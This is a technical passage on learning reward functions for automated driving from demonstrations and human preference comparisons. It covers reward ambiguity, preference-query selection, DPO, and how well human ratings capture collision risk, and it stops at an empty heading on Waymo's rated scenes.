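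This is reasonable support for the reply, but it doesn't address the first problem of this section. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single reward, and they inferred only one number in each experiment. With the weights for A, B and C, the log-probability is flat along *t*, so *c* is zero and the bound is infinite. The bounds for particular biases can also be very loose. For two actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.99 and a true one of 0.95, their limit on *D* is 320, which is too large to be reassuring.

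Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, are more pessimistic about wrong models. They simulated drivers merging on a motorway, with four possible rewards and different planning horizons, and measured how much information a fit given the correct horizon could provide about the true reward. Identifying the reward with certainty would require ln 4 (about 1.386) nats.

| Planning horizon (steps) | Information gained about the reward |
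|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 0.004 |

The far-sighted driver merged between two cars whatever the reward was, so the recordings contained almost no information about it. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake, which identified them. Hiring careful experts as demonstrators keeps bad habits out of the data, but if good drivers with different priorities all drive alike, it may also remove the differences needed to determine the reward weights.

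The information is useful only to someone who knows the driver is short-sighted. When Chan and colleagues instead fitted the usual noisily rational model to biased simulated people, the result could be worse than keeping the initial guess. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to do much better.

It is easy to misjudge a driver's foresight when inferring their reward. Suppose a driver follows closely, doesn't foresee that the car in front will slow for a junction, and has to brake hard. A model that assumes the driver saw this coming will infer that they don't mind braking hard. Common practice makes the opposite mistake of assuming too little foresight. Cao and colleagues point out that the standard maximum-entropy formula tacitly treats the demonstrator as short-sighted, and a planner that scores five-second trajectories leaves out whatever the driver was preparing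 for in the sixth second. Levine and Koltun's *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* requires less foresight, because the recorded trajectory only has to be better than small variations on it.

Wu and colleagues also assume that the noise level is 1 for everyone. This is harmless if all choices are equally noisy, because it only rescales the weights. But suppose the true weight on the gap is 3 and drivers are tired, so cost differences affect their choices half as much. Then 38% follow closely instead of 27%, and a fit that assumes ordinary noise estimates the weight at 2.5. If people are more distracted in heavy traffic, where most decisions about gaps happen, the fit will underestimate the gap's weight relative to the others.

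Differences between people can also be mistaken for noise. If half the drivers always hang back and half always follow closely, a single reward fitted to all of them makes the two behaviours equally good, which isn't true for any of the drivers. *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2020) learns a distribution of cost functions instead, and people in its user study recognised the driving styles that it separated.

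Demonstrations also don't show which options the driver considered. If the model includes a lane change among the available options, but the driver had ruled it out because a motorcycle was coming up fast, the fitted reward will penalize changing lanes. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that in the most extreme case such an error pushes the estimate towards the opposite of the true reward, although other such errors do much less damage.

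The combined effect of these problems in real traffic is hard to judge because few researchers check it. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) tested one driver model learned by IRL on natural driving data. Only 40% of the model's predictions had the right basic manoeuvre, such as changing lanes or continuing to follow the vehicle ahead.

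### Missing and correlated features

A fit can only explain behaviour with the features it includes. Suppose drivers also dislike leaving room for another car to cut in, which happens only in A and adds 1 to its cost. With true weights of 1 on everything, A, B and C now cost 3, 1 and 3. A fit without the cut-in feature can match these costs exactly with weights of (1.5, 1, 1), so it attributes the dislike of being cut in on to extra impatience. On a single-lane road, where nobody can cut in, the planner will put too much weight on saving time.

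*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) compared cost functions with and without a feature for courtesy, defined as the inconvenience that a car causes another driver. The researchers fitted both to 100 lane changes from a Californian motorway and tested them on another 53. The cost function with courtesy reproduced the human driving better. Without the courtesy feature, any consideration that drivers showed for others would have to be represented as something else, such as a preference for gentle acceleration.

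A feature can also be on the list but never tested. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, give the example of Alice, who tunes a program that buys plane tickets. She adjusts the weights on price and stopovers until it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants. She would pay $3 to avoid flying overnight, but the program never wrongly picked an overnight flight while she was tuning it, so she forgets to add a penalty, and the next time it buys an overnight ticket. Learning from recorded driving has the same weakness, since motorway data, for example, can't show how much room drivers leave for a child on a scooter.

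Adding more features helps with this but makes the ambiguity worse, especially when the features are correlated. If short gaps and hard braking always occurred in the same proportion, the data would determine only a weighted sum of their two weights. Strong correlation causes nearly as much trouble. In ordinary regression, a correlation of 0.95 between two features makes the standard errors of their weights about 3.2 times as large as they would be if the features were uncorrelated, and the arithmetic here is similar. An L1 penalty tends to keep one of two correlated features and drop the other, and which one it drops may depend on chance variation in the sample.

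In *Analyzing the Suitability of Cost Functions for Explaining and Imitating Human Driving Behavior*, Naumann, Sun and colleagues (2020) examined which features explain human driving. They reviewed the cost functions in the literature, set out conditions that demonstrations must meet to be suitable for IRL, and fitted weights to human trajectories in three kinds of scenario, because a cost function that suits one may not suit another. *Driving Style Encoder* (2019) goes further, training a neural network to produce a different reward for each situation. Weights that change from scene to scene may reflect a real change in people's priorities or just a missing feature, and the fit alone can't distinguish between the two.

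### Checks on a fitted reward

Engineers can find much of this ambiguity before the car drives anywhere new. The cheapest check is to look for a combination of features that hardly varies among the candidates in the training scenes, since the data can't determine the weights in that direction. (The covariance matrix of the features, averaged over scenes, will show it as an eigenvalue near zero.)

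A fuller version keeps every set of weights that fits, not just the best one, and gives each its posterior probability. In the running example, suppose every *t* between −1/2 and 1/2, the range in which no weight is negative, is equally likely at first. They remain equally likely after any number of recordings of A, B and C in the proportions above. A sixth of these values favour D over E. The average weights are (1, 1, 1), so a planner that uses the average will drive E, and the disagreement will be visible only in the spread. Mindermann and colleagues report how uncertain the posterior is and how much is lost by planning with its average in environments not used for training.

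It is also worth refitting on subsets of the data, split by driver, road and time of day as well as at random. If the gap's weight is 3 in the morning and 1 in the evening, either there are two kinds of driver or a feature is missing. But stable weights don't prove that the data determine them. If every refit of the running example starts at (1, 1, 1) without a penalty, *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ − 2*w*₃ will equal 1 however the data are split, because no recording of A, B and C can change it. The refits should therefore also vary the starting weights and the type of penalty.

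The check most relevant to behavior on the road is to take several fits that explain held-out recordings about equally well and search a simulator for scenes where they lead the planner to choose differently. With linear rewards, the search can look for pairs of candidates that differ in the combination that equals 2 for A, B and C. That combination is −1 for D and 2 for E, and the fits will disagree about any pair that differs this much. Some of the scenes the search finds will be absurd, and someone has to discard them. The rest show what to record next, or what to ask people about where recordings are rare or dangerous to collect.

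The search compares only rewards that the engineers thought to fit, so it can miss an error that all those rewards share. Even if the rewards agree, every fit may lack a feature for courtesy or treat a gap that the driver misjudged as one the driver chose.

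## Asking people to compare trajectories

When two rewards explain the recordings equally well but lead the planner to different trajectories in a new scene, engineers can show people both trajectories and ask which is better. This is called a preference query. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), which describes a software library for this kind of learning, notes that a choice between two trajectories provides only one bit of information at most. Much of the research is therefore about which questions to ask.

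### Fitting weights to answers

The standard model of the answers is the Bradley-Terry model. It is the maximum-entropy model with only two trajectories on offer, so the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference in their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,C(A) - C(B)}}$$

If the two trajectories have equal rewards, the probability of preferring A is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 0.95 if A's reward is higher by 3.

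Take the weights from the earlier fit to one driver who followed closely: 1.489 on delay, 0.845 on gap shortfall and 1.090 on discomfort. Hanging back (A) then costs 2.978 and following closely (B) costs 0.845, so the model gives a probability of 0.106 that a rater prefers A. Suppose the rater prefers it anyway. The gradient for a comparison is

$$\frac{\partial \ln P(A \succ B)}{\partial w_i} = \big(1 - P(A \succ B)\big)\,\big(f_i(B) - f_i(A)\big)$$

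The difference in features is −2 for delay, 1 for gap shortfall and 0 for discomfort, and the factor multiplying it is 0.894. A step of size 0.5 changes the weights to (0.595, 1.292, 1.090). The probability that the rater prefers A rises to about 0.525, and the planner switches from B to A.

The factor 1 − P makes the update larger when the model gave the rater's answer a lower probability. If the rater had preferred B, the more probable answer under the model, the same step would have lowered the gap weight by only 0.053.

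### How much one answer should count

With every weight at 1, the probability of preferring A to B was 0.269. The demonstration lowered it to 0.106, and one stated preference then raised it to about 0.525, more than reversing the demonstration's effect on this question.

That is partly because only one step was taken for each. A full fit repeats the steps until the weights stop changing, and then the amount of each kind of data matters. Suppose the delay weight is fixed at 1, 80 of 100 recorded drivers follow closely, and nine of ten raters prefer hanging back. Fitting the recordings alone gives a gap weight of 0.61, and fitting the answers alone gives 4.20. Pooling them gives 0.97, so the car still follows closely. To make A and B equally good, each answer would have to count 7.5 times as much as each recording.

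Where the difference between people's answers and the recorded driving is a matter of taste, there is a good case for giving the answers extra weight, because the recordings also reflect hurry and misjudged gaps in traffic. But picking a trajectory on a screen has no consequences for the rater, and it is doubtful how well people judge danger from a clip. A sensible compromise is to ask several people the same question and to trust passengers who have just felt both options more than people who have watched an animation.

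The answer also lowered the delay weight by 0.894, twice as much as it raised the gap weight, so the planner will now do less to avoid delay on roads where gaps don't matter. The rater may have had no opinion about that. Apart from noise, a preference for A over B shows only that the gap weight is more than twice the delay weight, not which of the two was wrong.

### Choosing the next question

Some questions can't reduce the ambiguity. Under the weights (1 + *t*, 1 + 2*t*, 1 − 2*t*), the cost of B is exactly 1 lower than that of A for every *t*, so asking people to compare A and B provides no information about *t*. The useful comparison is between D, in which the car brakes firmly to open a gap, and E, in which it follows closely, because the probability of preferring D ranges from 0.08 when *t* is −1/2 to 0.62 when *t* is 1/2.

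Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, automated the choice of question with a method called volume removal. The software keeps a probability distribution over the weights and repeats four steps:

1. Draw many sets of weights from the current distribution.
2. For each possible question and each possible answer, compute how much of the distribution that answer would remove on average.
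3. Score the question by the smaller of the two amounts, and ask the question with the highest score.
4. Multiply the probability of each set of weights by the probability it gives to the actual answer, then rescale so that the total is 1.

Written out, the score of a question is

$$\min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(A \succ B \mid w)],\;\; \mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(B \succ A \mid w)]\,\big\}$$

In simulated driving, this reached the true reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions actively.

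The score has a flaw, though. Its two terms always add up to 1, so it can't exceed 1/2, and it reaches 1/2 whenever the answer is a coin toss. Two identical trajectories achieve this under any weights. In practice, volume removal often produces pairs that are so alike that people struggle to answer, and *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) proposed maximising information gain instead:

$$H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big]$$

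Here *H* is entropy. The first term is large when the engineer can't predict the answer, and the second is small when a rater with any particular weights would be sure of their answer. So a good question is one that people would answer confidently but differently depending on what they value.

The two scores can be compared on the running example, with every *t* between −1/2 and 1/2 equally likely:

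| Question | Volume removal score | Information gain about *t* |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.27 | 0 bits |
| D or E | 0.30 | 0.10 bits |
| A or an exact copy of A | 0.50 | 0 bits |

Volume removal ranks the useless third question first and hardly distinguishes the other two. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh also recommend letting people answer "about equal", because that answer also informs the fit.

Bıyık and colleagues also describe selection rules that search for the best trajectory directly instead of learning the weights, which takes fewer answers. These rules suit a robot with one fixed task better than a car, which keeps meeting new scenes. A weight that made no difference in the training scenes may determine which trajectory is best in a new one.

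### Asking in batches

In the driving simulator used in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018), searching for the best question took 79.2 seconds when questions were chosen one at a time. The paper's faster method chooses ten at once. It scores 500,000 random pairs of trajectories and keeps the 200 most informative. Many of these pairs are nearly the same question, so the method finds the two most similar, drops the less informative one, and repeats until ten remain.

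This took 5.5 seconds per question. Some of the speedup comes from drawing the pairs in advance, which the slower method didn't do. Batches can also require more questions in total, because the first answer can't influence the choice of the second question. The worst-case guarantee is weak. Coming within 10% of the best possible strategy could take 23 times as many questions, although the proof assumes that nine in ten questions are worthless. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) later switched to information gain and used a probability model that makes batches of informative but dissimilar questions more likely to be chosen.

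Ten people then each answered 150 questions about simulated driving. The reward had features for staying in the lane, speed, heading and avoiding collisions. After about 70 answers, the learned rewards produced safe and sensible steering in a test scene with fixed speed. Most people's weights were very similar, but two people's differed on collisions. One preferred crashing to leaving the road, and the other mistook some crashes for near misses and accepted them to keep up speed. The second person's collision weight therefore partly reflects how the animation looked, and the fit can't separate this from what the person values.

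### Why informative questions look unrealistic

Choosing questions by information gain favours exaggerated trajectories. If D and E each lasted three times as long and repeated the manoeuvre throughout, every difference in cost would triple and the question would provide about 0.29 bits instead of 0.10. An optimiser that can choose any steering and acceleration will exaggerate in the same way, because the score does not require trajectories that people would drive.

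*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki et al., 2021) gives an example of a question generated using information gain. In one option the car repeatedly crashes into another vehicle, and in the other it leaves the road and starts driving backwards. The answer indicates how a person weighs collisions against lane-keeping, but most drivers have never had to form a preference between the two. It also reveals little about the smaller differences that make up a driving style.

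Their remedy is to show only trajectories that are the best choice under some plausible reward. The software draws sets of weights from the current distribution and picks the pair that maximises

$$p(w_i)\,p(w_j) + \mu\,\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert$$

The first term favours weights that are likely given the answers so far, the second favours weights that differ from each other, and μ sets the balance between them. A planner then finds the best trajectory for each set of weights, and the person compares these trajectories.

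However, different weights can lead to the same trajectory. In the first scene, the weights (1, 1, 1) and (1.5, 2, 0) both lead to B, so the question would compare B with itself. In the second scene, they lead to E and D, respectively. We therefore need to choose the scene as carefully as the weights. Realistic options also rarely involve a crash, so we learn little from the answers about how bad a crash is.

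Katz and colleagues tested the method on 15 licensed drivers, who each answered 100 chosen questions and then 75 standard ones. The fit weighted four hand-written features and used a small neural network to learn a fifth from each driver's answers. The fifth feature improved predictions of answers to the standard questions by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers. The exception was the driver whose answers the four features already predicted best. This suggests that comparisons can reveal a missing feature, which a fit to recordings may hide by distorting the weights of the other features.

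### Demonstrations first, then questions

An algorithm that learns a reward only from comparisons needs many of them to learn even basic preferences, such as that people dislike crashing. To avoid this, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, use demonstrations to set the initial distribution over reward weights and then refine it with comparisons. In a driving simulator with a known true reward, ten comparisons after one demonstration gave as good an estimate as 30 comparisons without one.

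If demonstrations are collected first, the comparison questions can target whatever they left unclear. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes demonstrations as informative but imprecise, and comparisons as a way to isolate specific ambiguities.

In the driving simulator, three demonstrations were better than one only over roughly the first ten questions. On a simulated robot arm, which is harder to demonstrate on, three were worse than one. Palan and colleagues attribute this to poor demonstrations, which concentrate the initial distribution in the wrong place. The simulated demonstrator planned with the true reward, so the driving result doesn't show how many answers it takes to correct a demonstrator's bad habit.

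The method uses two numbers, one for demonstrations and one for answers, to represent how reliably people act on their reward. The engineer has to set their ratio, which determines how far an answer can override a habit shown in the demonstrations. The initial distribution also leaves out the partition function Z, which accounts for what else the driver could have done. Without Z, a demonstration of B in the running example would be evidence for a low gap weight but not for a high delay weight, because B itself has no delay.

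A variant keeps the demonstration as a third option in each question and replaces it whenever the person prefers another option. This helped most when the demonstration was poor. In the driving simulator, it took far more than 25 ordinary questions to match the results of ten of these.

Fifteen people tried the basic method on a real robot arm. They preferred a robot that had learned from one demonstration and 15 questions to one that had learned from five demonstrations (p = 0.02). Many had trouble steering the arm, so the advantage may be smaller for cars, which most adults can already drive. Participants disliked waiting about 45 seconds for each question.

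### Reward models and direct preference optimisation

Recent work usually replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. Engineers collect pairs in which τ⁺ is the preferred trajectory and τ⁻ the rejected one, and train the network to minimise

$$-\ln \sigma\big(R(\tau^+) - R(\tau^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model again. RL then trains the planner to obtain more of this reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original planner.

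Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which comes from work on language models, skips the separate reward model. It relies on a formula for the policy that best balances the reward against that penalty. If β is the strength of the penalty and π_ref is the original policy, the best policy in scene *o* is

$$\pi(\tau|o) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau|o)\, e^{R(\tau)/\beta}}{Z(o)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad R(\tau) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(\tau|o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau|o)} + \beta \ln Z(o)$$

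A comparison involves only the difference between two rewards in the same scene, so the term with Z(*o*) cancels. Substituting the rest into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss:

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(\tau^+|o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^+|o)} - \ln\frac{\pi(\tau^-|o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^-|o)}\right]\right)$$

Training on this loss makes the preferred trajectory more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the original policy.

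β determines how much people's answers can change a habit. Suppose the original policy is the model fitted to the driver who followed closely, which gives A a probability of 0.094, B 0.792 and C 0.114, and that three raters in four prefer A to B. The loss is lowest when the odds of A against B are 3^(1/β) times their original value. With β = 1, the odds rise from 0.12 to 0.36, and the car still mostly follows closely. With β = 0.1, they rise to about 7,000 to 1, and the opinion of the one rater in four who prefers B has practically no effect.

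The loss also ignores every trajectory outside the pair. Suppose training on a preference for A over B changes the probabilities of A, B and C to 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94. With β = 1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.023 because B has lost far more probability than A. Yet the car now almost always follows C and brakes late, even though the comparison didn't include C. One safeguard is to add a term that rewards a high probability for the preferred trajectory. CSN, one of the methods that Yang and colleagues survey, combines such a term with a form of DPO that learns from rankings of several trajectories.

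In driving, preference pairs often come from sources other than people comparing trajectories. *DriveDPO* (2025) builds them from similarity to human driving and rule-based safety scores, *VL-DPO* (2026) has a vision-language model choose one trajectory over 11 others, and *TakeAD* uses expert takeovers. Yang and colleagues warn that preference training may achieve little if the paired trajectories don't involve a real trade-off, for example between comfort and safety.

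### TrajHF and its aggressive drivers

The term "human feedback" can be used just as loosely. *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents TrajHF, which adjusts a trained planner to a particular driving style, in this case an aggressive one. The carmaker Li Auto helped develop it.

To find scenes where style matters, the researchers looked at takeovers and sorted them into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative". This led to a dataset of 4,489 clips of aggressive human driving, of which 3,835 served for training. For each scene the planner generates eight trajectories, and each receives a reward for closeness to what the human did:

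$$R = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{average deviation}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{deviation at the end})$$

Training then makes trajectories with above-average rewards more likely, while a second term keeps some of the planner's earlier behaviour. People's judgement enters this reward through the choice of clips rather than through comparisons of trajectories, so TrajHF is closer to imitating selected drivers.

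In the evaluation, five professional annotators compared trajectories on 199 test clips in which the original planner had strayed from the intended style. They rated the RL-trained planner at least as good as the original 75.2% of the time, compared with 65.3% for a planner trained on the same clips by ordinary imitation. But the measure counts ties as successes, so a planner identical to the original would have scored 100%. The ten-point gap could mean that RL matched the style better or only that it lost to the original less often. Distances between trajectories favour the first reading. On average, RL brought the planner's trajectories about 25% closer to the aggressive human's, while imitation brought them 16% closer.

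In one example, the original planner stays behind vulnerable road users, while the retrained one moves into the oncoming lane to pass them. Li and colleagues give no collision rate for the retrained planner on Li Auto's clips. TrajHF scored 94.0 on the NAVSIM benchmark, but it did so without pretraining on Li Auto's data and chose among 100 candidates, so the score is weak evidence about the effect of training for aggressive driving.

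### When raters judge decisions

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people add up the reward within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. They measure this by regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best that was possible from its starting point. For a clip that starts in state *s* and ends in *s′*,

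$$\text{regret} = V^*(s) - \big[R(\text{clip}) + V^*(s')\big]$$

where *V*\* is the reward that an ideal driver would collect from that state onwards. The clip with less regret is more likely to be preferred.

The two models differ most when clips start in different situations. For example, one car might crawl through a jam without a mistake, while another swerves carelessly on an open road and still makes good time. The second may collect more reward, but many people would say the first drove better.

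Driving questions usually show two trajectories from the same starting point, so *V*\*(*s*) cancels, but the value of the end state doesn't. Suppose every true weight is 1, and the rater notices that the slower car is about to brake for a junction just after the clip ends. If the rater expects B's short gap to cost 3 more than A's at that point, A is better by 2 overall and the rater prefers it with probability 0.88. A fit that assumes summed reward, with the delay weight at 1, has to raise the gap weight to 4 to match that probability. The higher weight may help a planner that looks only a few seconds ahead when it is near a junction, but on an open motorway it makes the car hang back when the rater would rather follow closely.

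In a grid-world delivery task, Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's preferences better than summed reward did, and that rewards learned with it led to better behaviour. They also proved that, with unlimited answers that follow the regret model, the regret model recovers a reward whose best policy is correct, whereas the summed-reward model can fail to. Using the regret model for cars is difficult because *V*\* depends on the reward that the engineer is trying to learn. Each update of the weights would require solving the driving problem again, with other road users in it.

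The assumed noise model can also be wrong. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) uses normally distributed noise instead of the Bradley-Terry form. Both models assign almost no probability to a wrong answer when the difference in reward is large, so one accidental key press can change the weights a lot. Assuming that a few per cent of answers are random would reduce this effect.

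### Incidental cues and asking for reasons

A reward model can predict people's answers to comparisons well for the wrong reasons. Tien, He and colleagues (2023) studied this on simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Their learned rewards had very low error on held-out comparisons, yet policies trained on them performed poorly. Irrelevant features that correlated with people's preferences, noisy answers and missing information about the scene all made the problem worse. Training on such a reward drove the policy into situations that the comparisons hadn't covered, where the predicted reward was high and the true reward was low.

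Showing both trajectories in the same scene removes some of these cues, such as the weather, but not those that differ between the trajectories. If the car with the longer gap also ends every clip at a lower speed, a network may learn to reward low speed. The network would still predict new answers of the same kind well, but a planner that maximised its reward might drive very slowly on an empty motorway. CPO++, another method in the survey by Yang and colleagues, is designed to weaken such associations by altering the model's perception and reasoning during preference training.

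Engineers could also ask people to explain their choices. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, had people compare paths of a simulated off-road robot and tick reasons such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness. They trained a network on 350 comparisons to predict both the choice and the reasons, then added its reward to the ordinary task reward at one of two strengths. Three annotators later compared the resulting robots without knowing which was which. The table shows how often each robot reached its goal without a collision and how often annotators preferred it in the comparisons.

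| Reward model trained on | Success, weaker reward | Preferred, weaker reward | Success, stronger reward | Preferred, stronger reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with a penalty on large or jumpy rewards | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with the penalty | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

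Asking people for reasons as well as choices worked much better than asking for choices alone. But a simple penalty on rewards that were large or changed abruptly, which requires no human input, did at least as well, and adding reasons to the penalty brought no consistent gain. The simulator contained one robot and fixed obstacles, so the results may not carry over to traffic.

The reasons may also have constrained the network's reward too little, since the network only had to predict them alongside it. With a linear reward, an engineer can use a reason more directly. If the rater prefers A to B because of the gap, the step can change the gap weight alone, from 0.845 to 1.292, and leave the delay weight at 1.489. The probability of preferring A then rises only from 0.106 to 0.156, so it takes more answers to change the car's behaviour, but an objection to tailgating doesn't make the planner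 slower on empty roads.

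## How well human ratings measure collision risk

Raters who prefer a longer following distance can see the difference on the screen, but nobody can see a crash risk of one in a million. For ratings to set the weight on collisions, raters must agree with each other, they must notice danger when a clip contains it, and their answers must determine how bad a crash is compared with, say, a minute's delay. Meeting one of these conditions doesn't guarantee the others. Raters may agree because they all miss the same hazard, and even raters who judge every clip correctly may reveal very little about the size of the penalty.

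### Agreement between raters

Raw agreement is misleading when danger is rare. If two people each call a random 95% of clips safe, they will agree on about 90% of clips by chance. Researchers therefore use statistics that allow for this, such as Cohen's kappa for two raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to more raters and to ordered scales.

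How closely raters agree depends heavily on what they are asked. In *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025), two raters of driving scenes had a kappa of 0.93 on whether there was a stop sign, 0.69 on traffic density and only 0.33 on visibility at the junction. Visibility probably takes the most judgement of the three, and it matters a good deal for risk.

Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, asked raters directly about danger. They ran a simple emergency-braking system on drone recordings of real traffic and showed three automotive engineers top-down replays of the moments when it would have braked. The engineers judged whether the situation was critical, whether a collision would have followed without braking, whether they would want the car to intervene,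 and whether the system was right to do so. Alpha was between 0.64 and 0.71 on these questions, close to the 0.67 usually treated as the minimum for acceptable reliability. On each question, all three engineers agreed on roughly 70% of the 204 events.

Much of the disagreement was about the dangerous events. Betschinske and Peters also calculated whether the car would have hit something if it had kept its acceleration constant along its recorded path. By this rule, 36 events would have ended in a collision and 168 would not. When the engineers saw these results, at least one was neutral or disagreed in 21 of the 36 collision events, compared with 15 of the 168 others. They had some reason to hesitate, because in 18 of those 21 events a very slight change in speed would have avoided the collision. Still, a fairly high overall agreement rate can come mostly from obviously safe clips.

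Even trained raters disagree. In *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving*, three trained raters watched videos of drivers taking over from automation and reached an average weighted kappa of 0.67. Their scores differed by more than three points in 6 of 66 cases, which they then discussed. A dataset with a single annotator, such as the one behind the automated driving judge DriveCritic, can't show how much raters disagree.

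### Whether people see danger in a clip

Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025), in *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, tested whether people can anticipate problems in automated driving. They collected drivers' own videos of automated cars swerving, braking sharply or breaking traffic rules, and made a second version of 40 clips that stopped 0.4 seconds before the event. Of 189 responses to the shortened clips, only 61 (32%) predicted that something would go wrong.

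Nearly all the participants had been driving for more than three years, so ordinary driving experience wasn't enough. Experience may still help. In work by Crundall that Betschinske and Peters cite, experienced drivers predicted hazards better than novices. The 32% is also hard to interpret by itself because every clip led to an event, so the study can't show how often the same people would have expected trouble in an uneventful clip. Some software failures may also give a viewer no warning.

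People who saw the whole clip rated the situation's risk at 4.61 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.01 for the shortened version. Hindsight may explain part of the difference. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, an experiment unrelated to driving, people judged outcomes 61% likely under hindsight instructions and 50% likely under foresight instructions. But the full driving clips also contained real evidence of how serious the event was. The opposite error may matter more for a planner, because most risky overtakes end harmlessly and a rater who has watched one end well may decide that it was safe.

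In a regression by Xiang and colleagues, ratings of perceived risk also depended much more on how dangerous an event would be (a coefficient of 0.77) than on how likely people thought it was (0.30).

Another difficulty is that risk ratings can fall as speed rises. *Putting ChatGPT vision (GPT-4V) to the test* draws on risk ratings of 210 photographs taken from a car on German roads, with an average of 653 raters per photograph. The faster the car had been going, the lower the average rating (r = −0.63). A photograph doesn't show speed, but *Effects of roadside memorials on drivers' risk perception and eye movements* found a weaker negative correlation between risk ratings and speed limits (r = −0.18). The fastest roads in that study lacked many of the things participants gave as reasons for risk, such as junctions, pedestrians and dense traffic.

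The raters' approach is a sensible way to judge how often conflicts occur, but it doesn't account for severity, and a crash at 110 km/h is far worse than one at 30 km/h. A reward model trained on such ratings might learn that speed itself is safe. Averaging over 653 raters doesn't correct an error they share. Using video doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Dynamic measurements of speed and risk perception during driving*, viewers of first-person racing videos misjudged speed in ways that depended on the type of road, the distance to the car ahead and whether the car was accelerating.

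A top-down view makes gaps easier to compare, but it hides what the driver could see, and Betschinske and Peters think this explains part of the disagreement between their engineers. Contact can also be hard to spot from above. In 38 events, the outlines of two road users overlapped at some point, usually because of measurement errors. The engineers were told to flag these overlaps, but individually caught between 50% and 97% of them, and all three missed the same one. In three other events, at least one engineer mistook a near miss for an overlap. So the participant in Bıyık and Sadigh's experiment who mistook crashes for near misses was not unusually careless.

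A single score also doesn't show how long the danger lasts, so a brief scare and a long stretch of tailgating can get the same rating. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, had 2,164 people watch short clips of motorway events and rate the most dangerous moment of each. To distinguish brief from lasting danger, the researchers reconstructed how perceived risk rose and fell during each event, using response patterns from people who had given continuous ratings in a simulator. On nine simulator events that they had set aside, the reconstruction had a typical error of 0.29 points on a ten-point scale. This is good evidence that ratings can be used to reconstruct how risky a ride feels, but the study didn't compare that feeling with crash rates.

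### Why the answers don't determine the crash penalty

Suppose raters agree and see every hazard, and one clip in 10,000 contains a crash. A set of 1,000 random pairs has 2,000 clips, so it contains 0.2 crashes on average and has an 82% chance of containing none. A set would need 50,000 pairs to contain ten crashes on average.

Even when a pair includes a crash, the rating shows only which clip the rater preferred, not by how much. The table shows how the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing the safe clip, P(safe), depends on *L*, the extra penalty for the crash.

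| Extra cost of the crash, *L* | P(safe) | Chance that 100 out of 100 raters choose the safe clip |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 0.993 | 51% |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 99.5% |
| 1.8 million | 1 | 100% |

A unanimous answer from 100 raters is strong evidence against a penalty of 3, but it hardly distinguishes a penalty of 10 from one of 1.8 million. That is roughly the difference between the published junction reward and one that allows a crash risk of one in a million. If 1% of raters press the wrong key and the fit doesn't account for this, the estimate of *L* will be about ln 99, or 4.6, however bad raters think a crash is.

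To learn the size of the collision penalty, one would have to ask people to choose between options such as a guaranteed delay and a small chance of a crash. A clip can't show a one-in-a-million chance, so the question would have to state it in writing, and people's answers in the earlier surveys of acceptable risk varied widely with the wording. Somebody therefore has to choose a standard for setting the penalty, and ratings are more useful for assessing the behaviour that leads up to a crash.

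### Waymo's rated driving scenes

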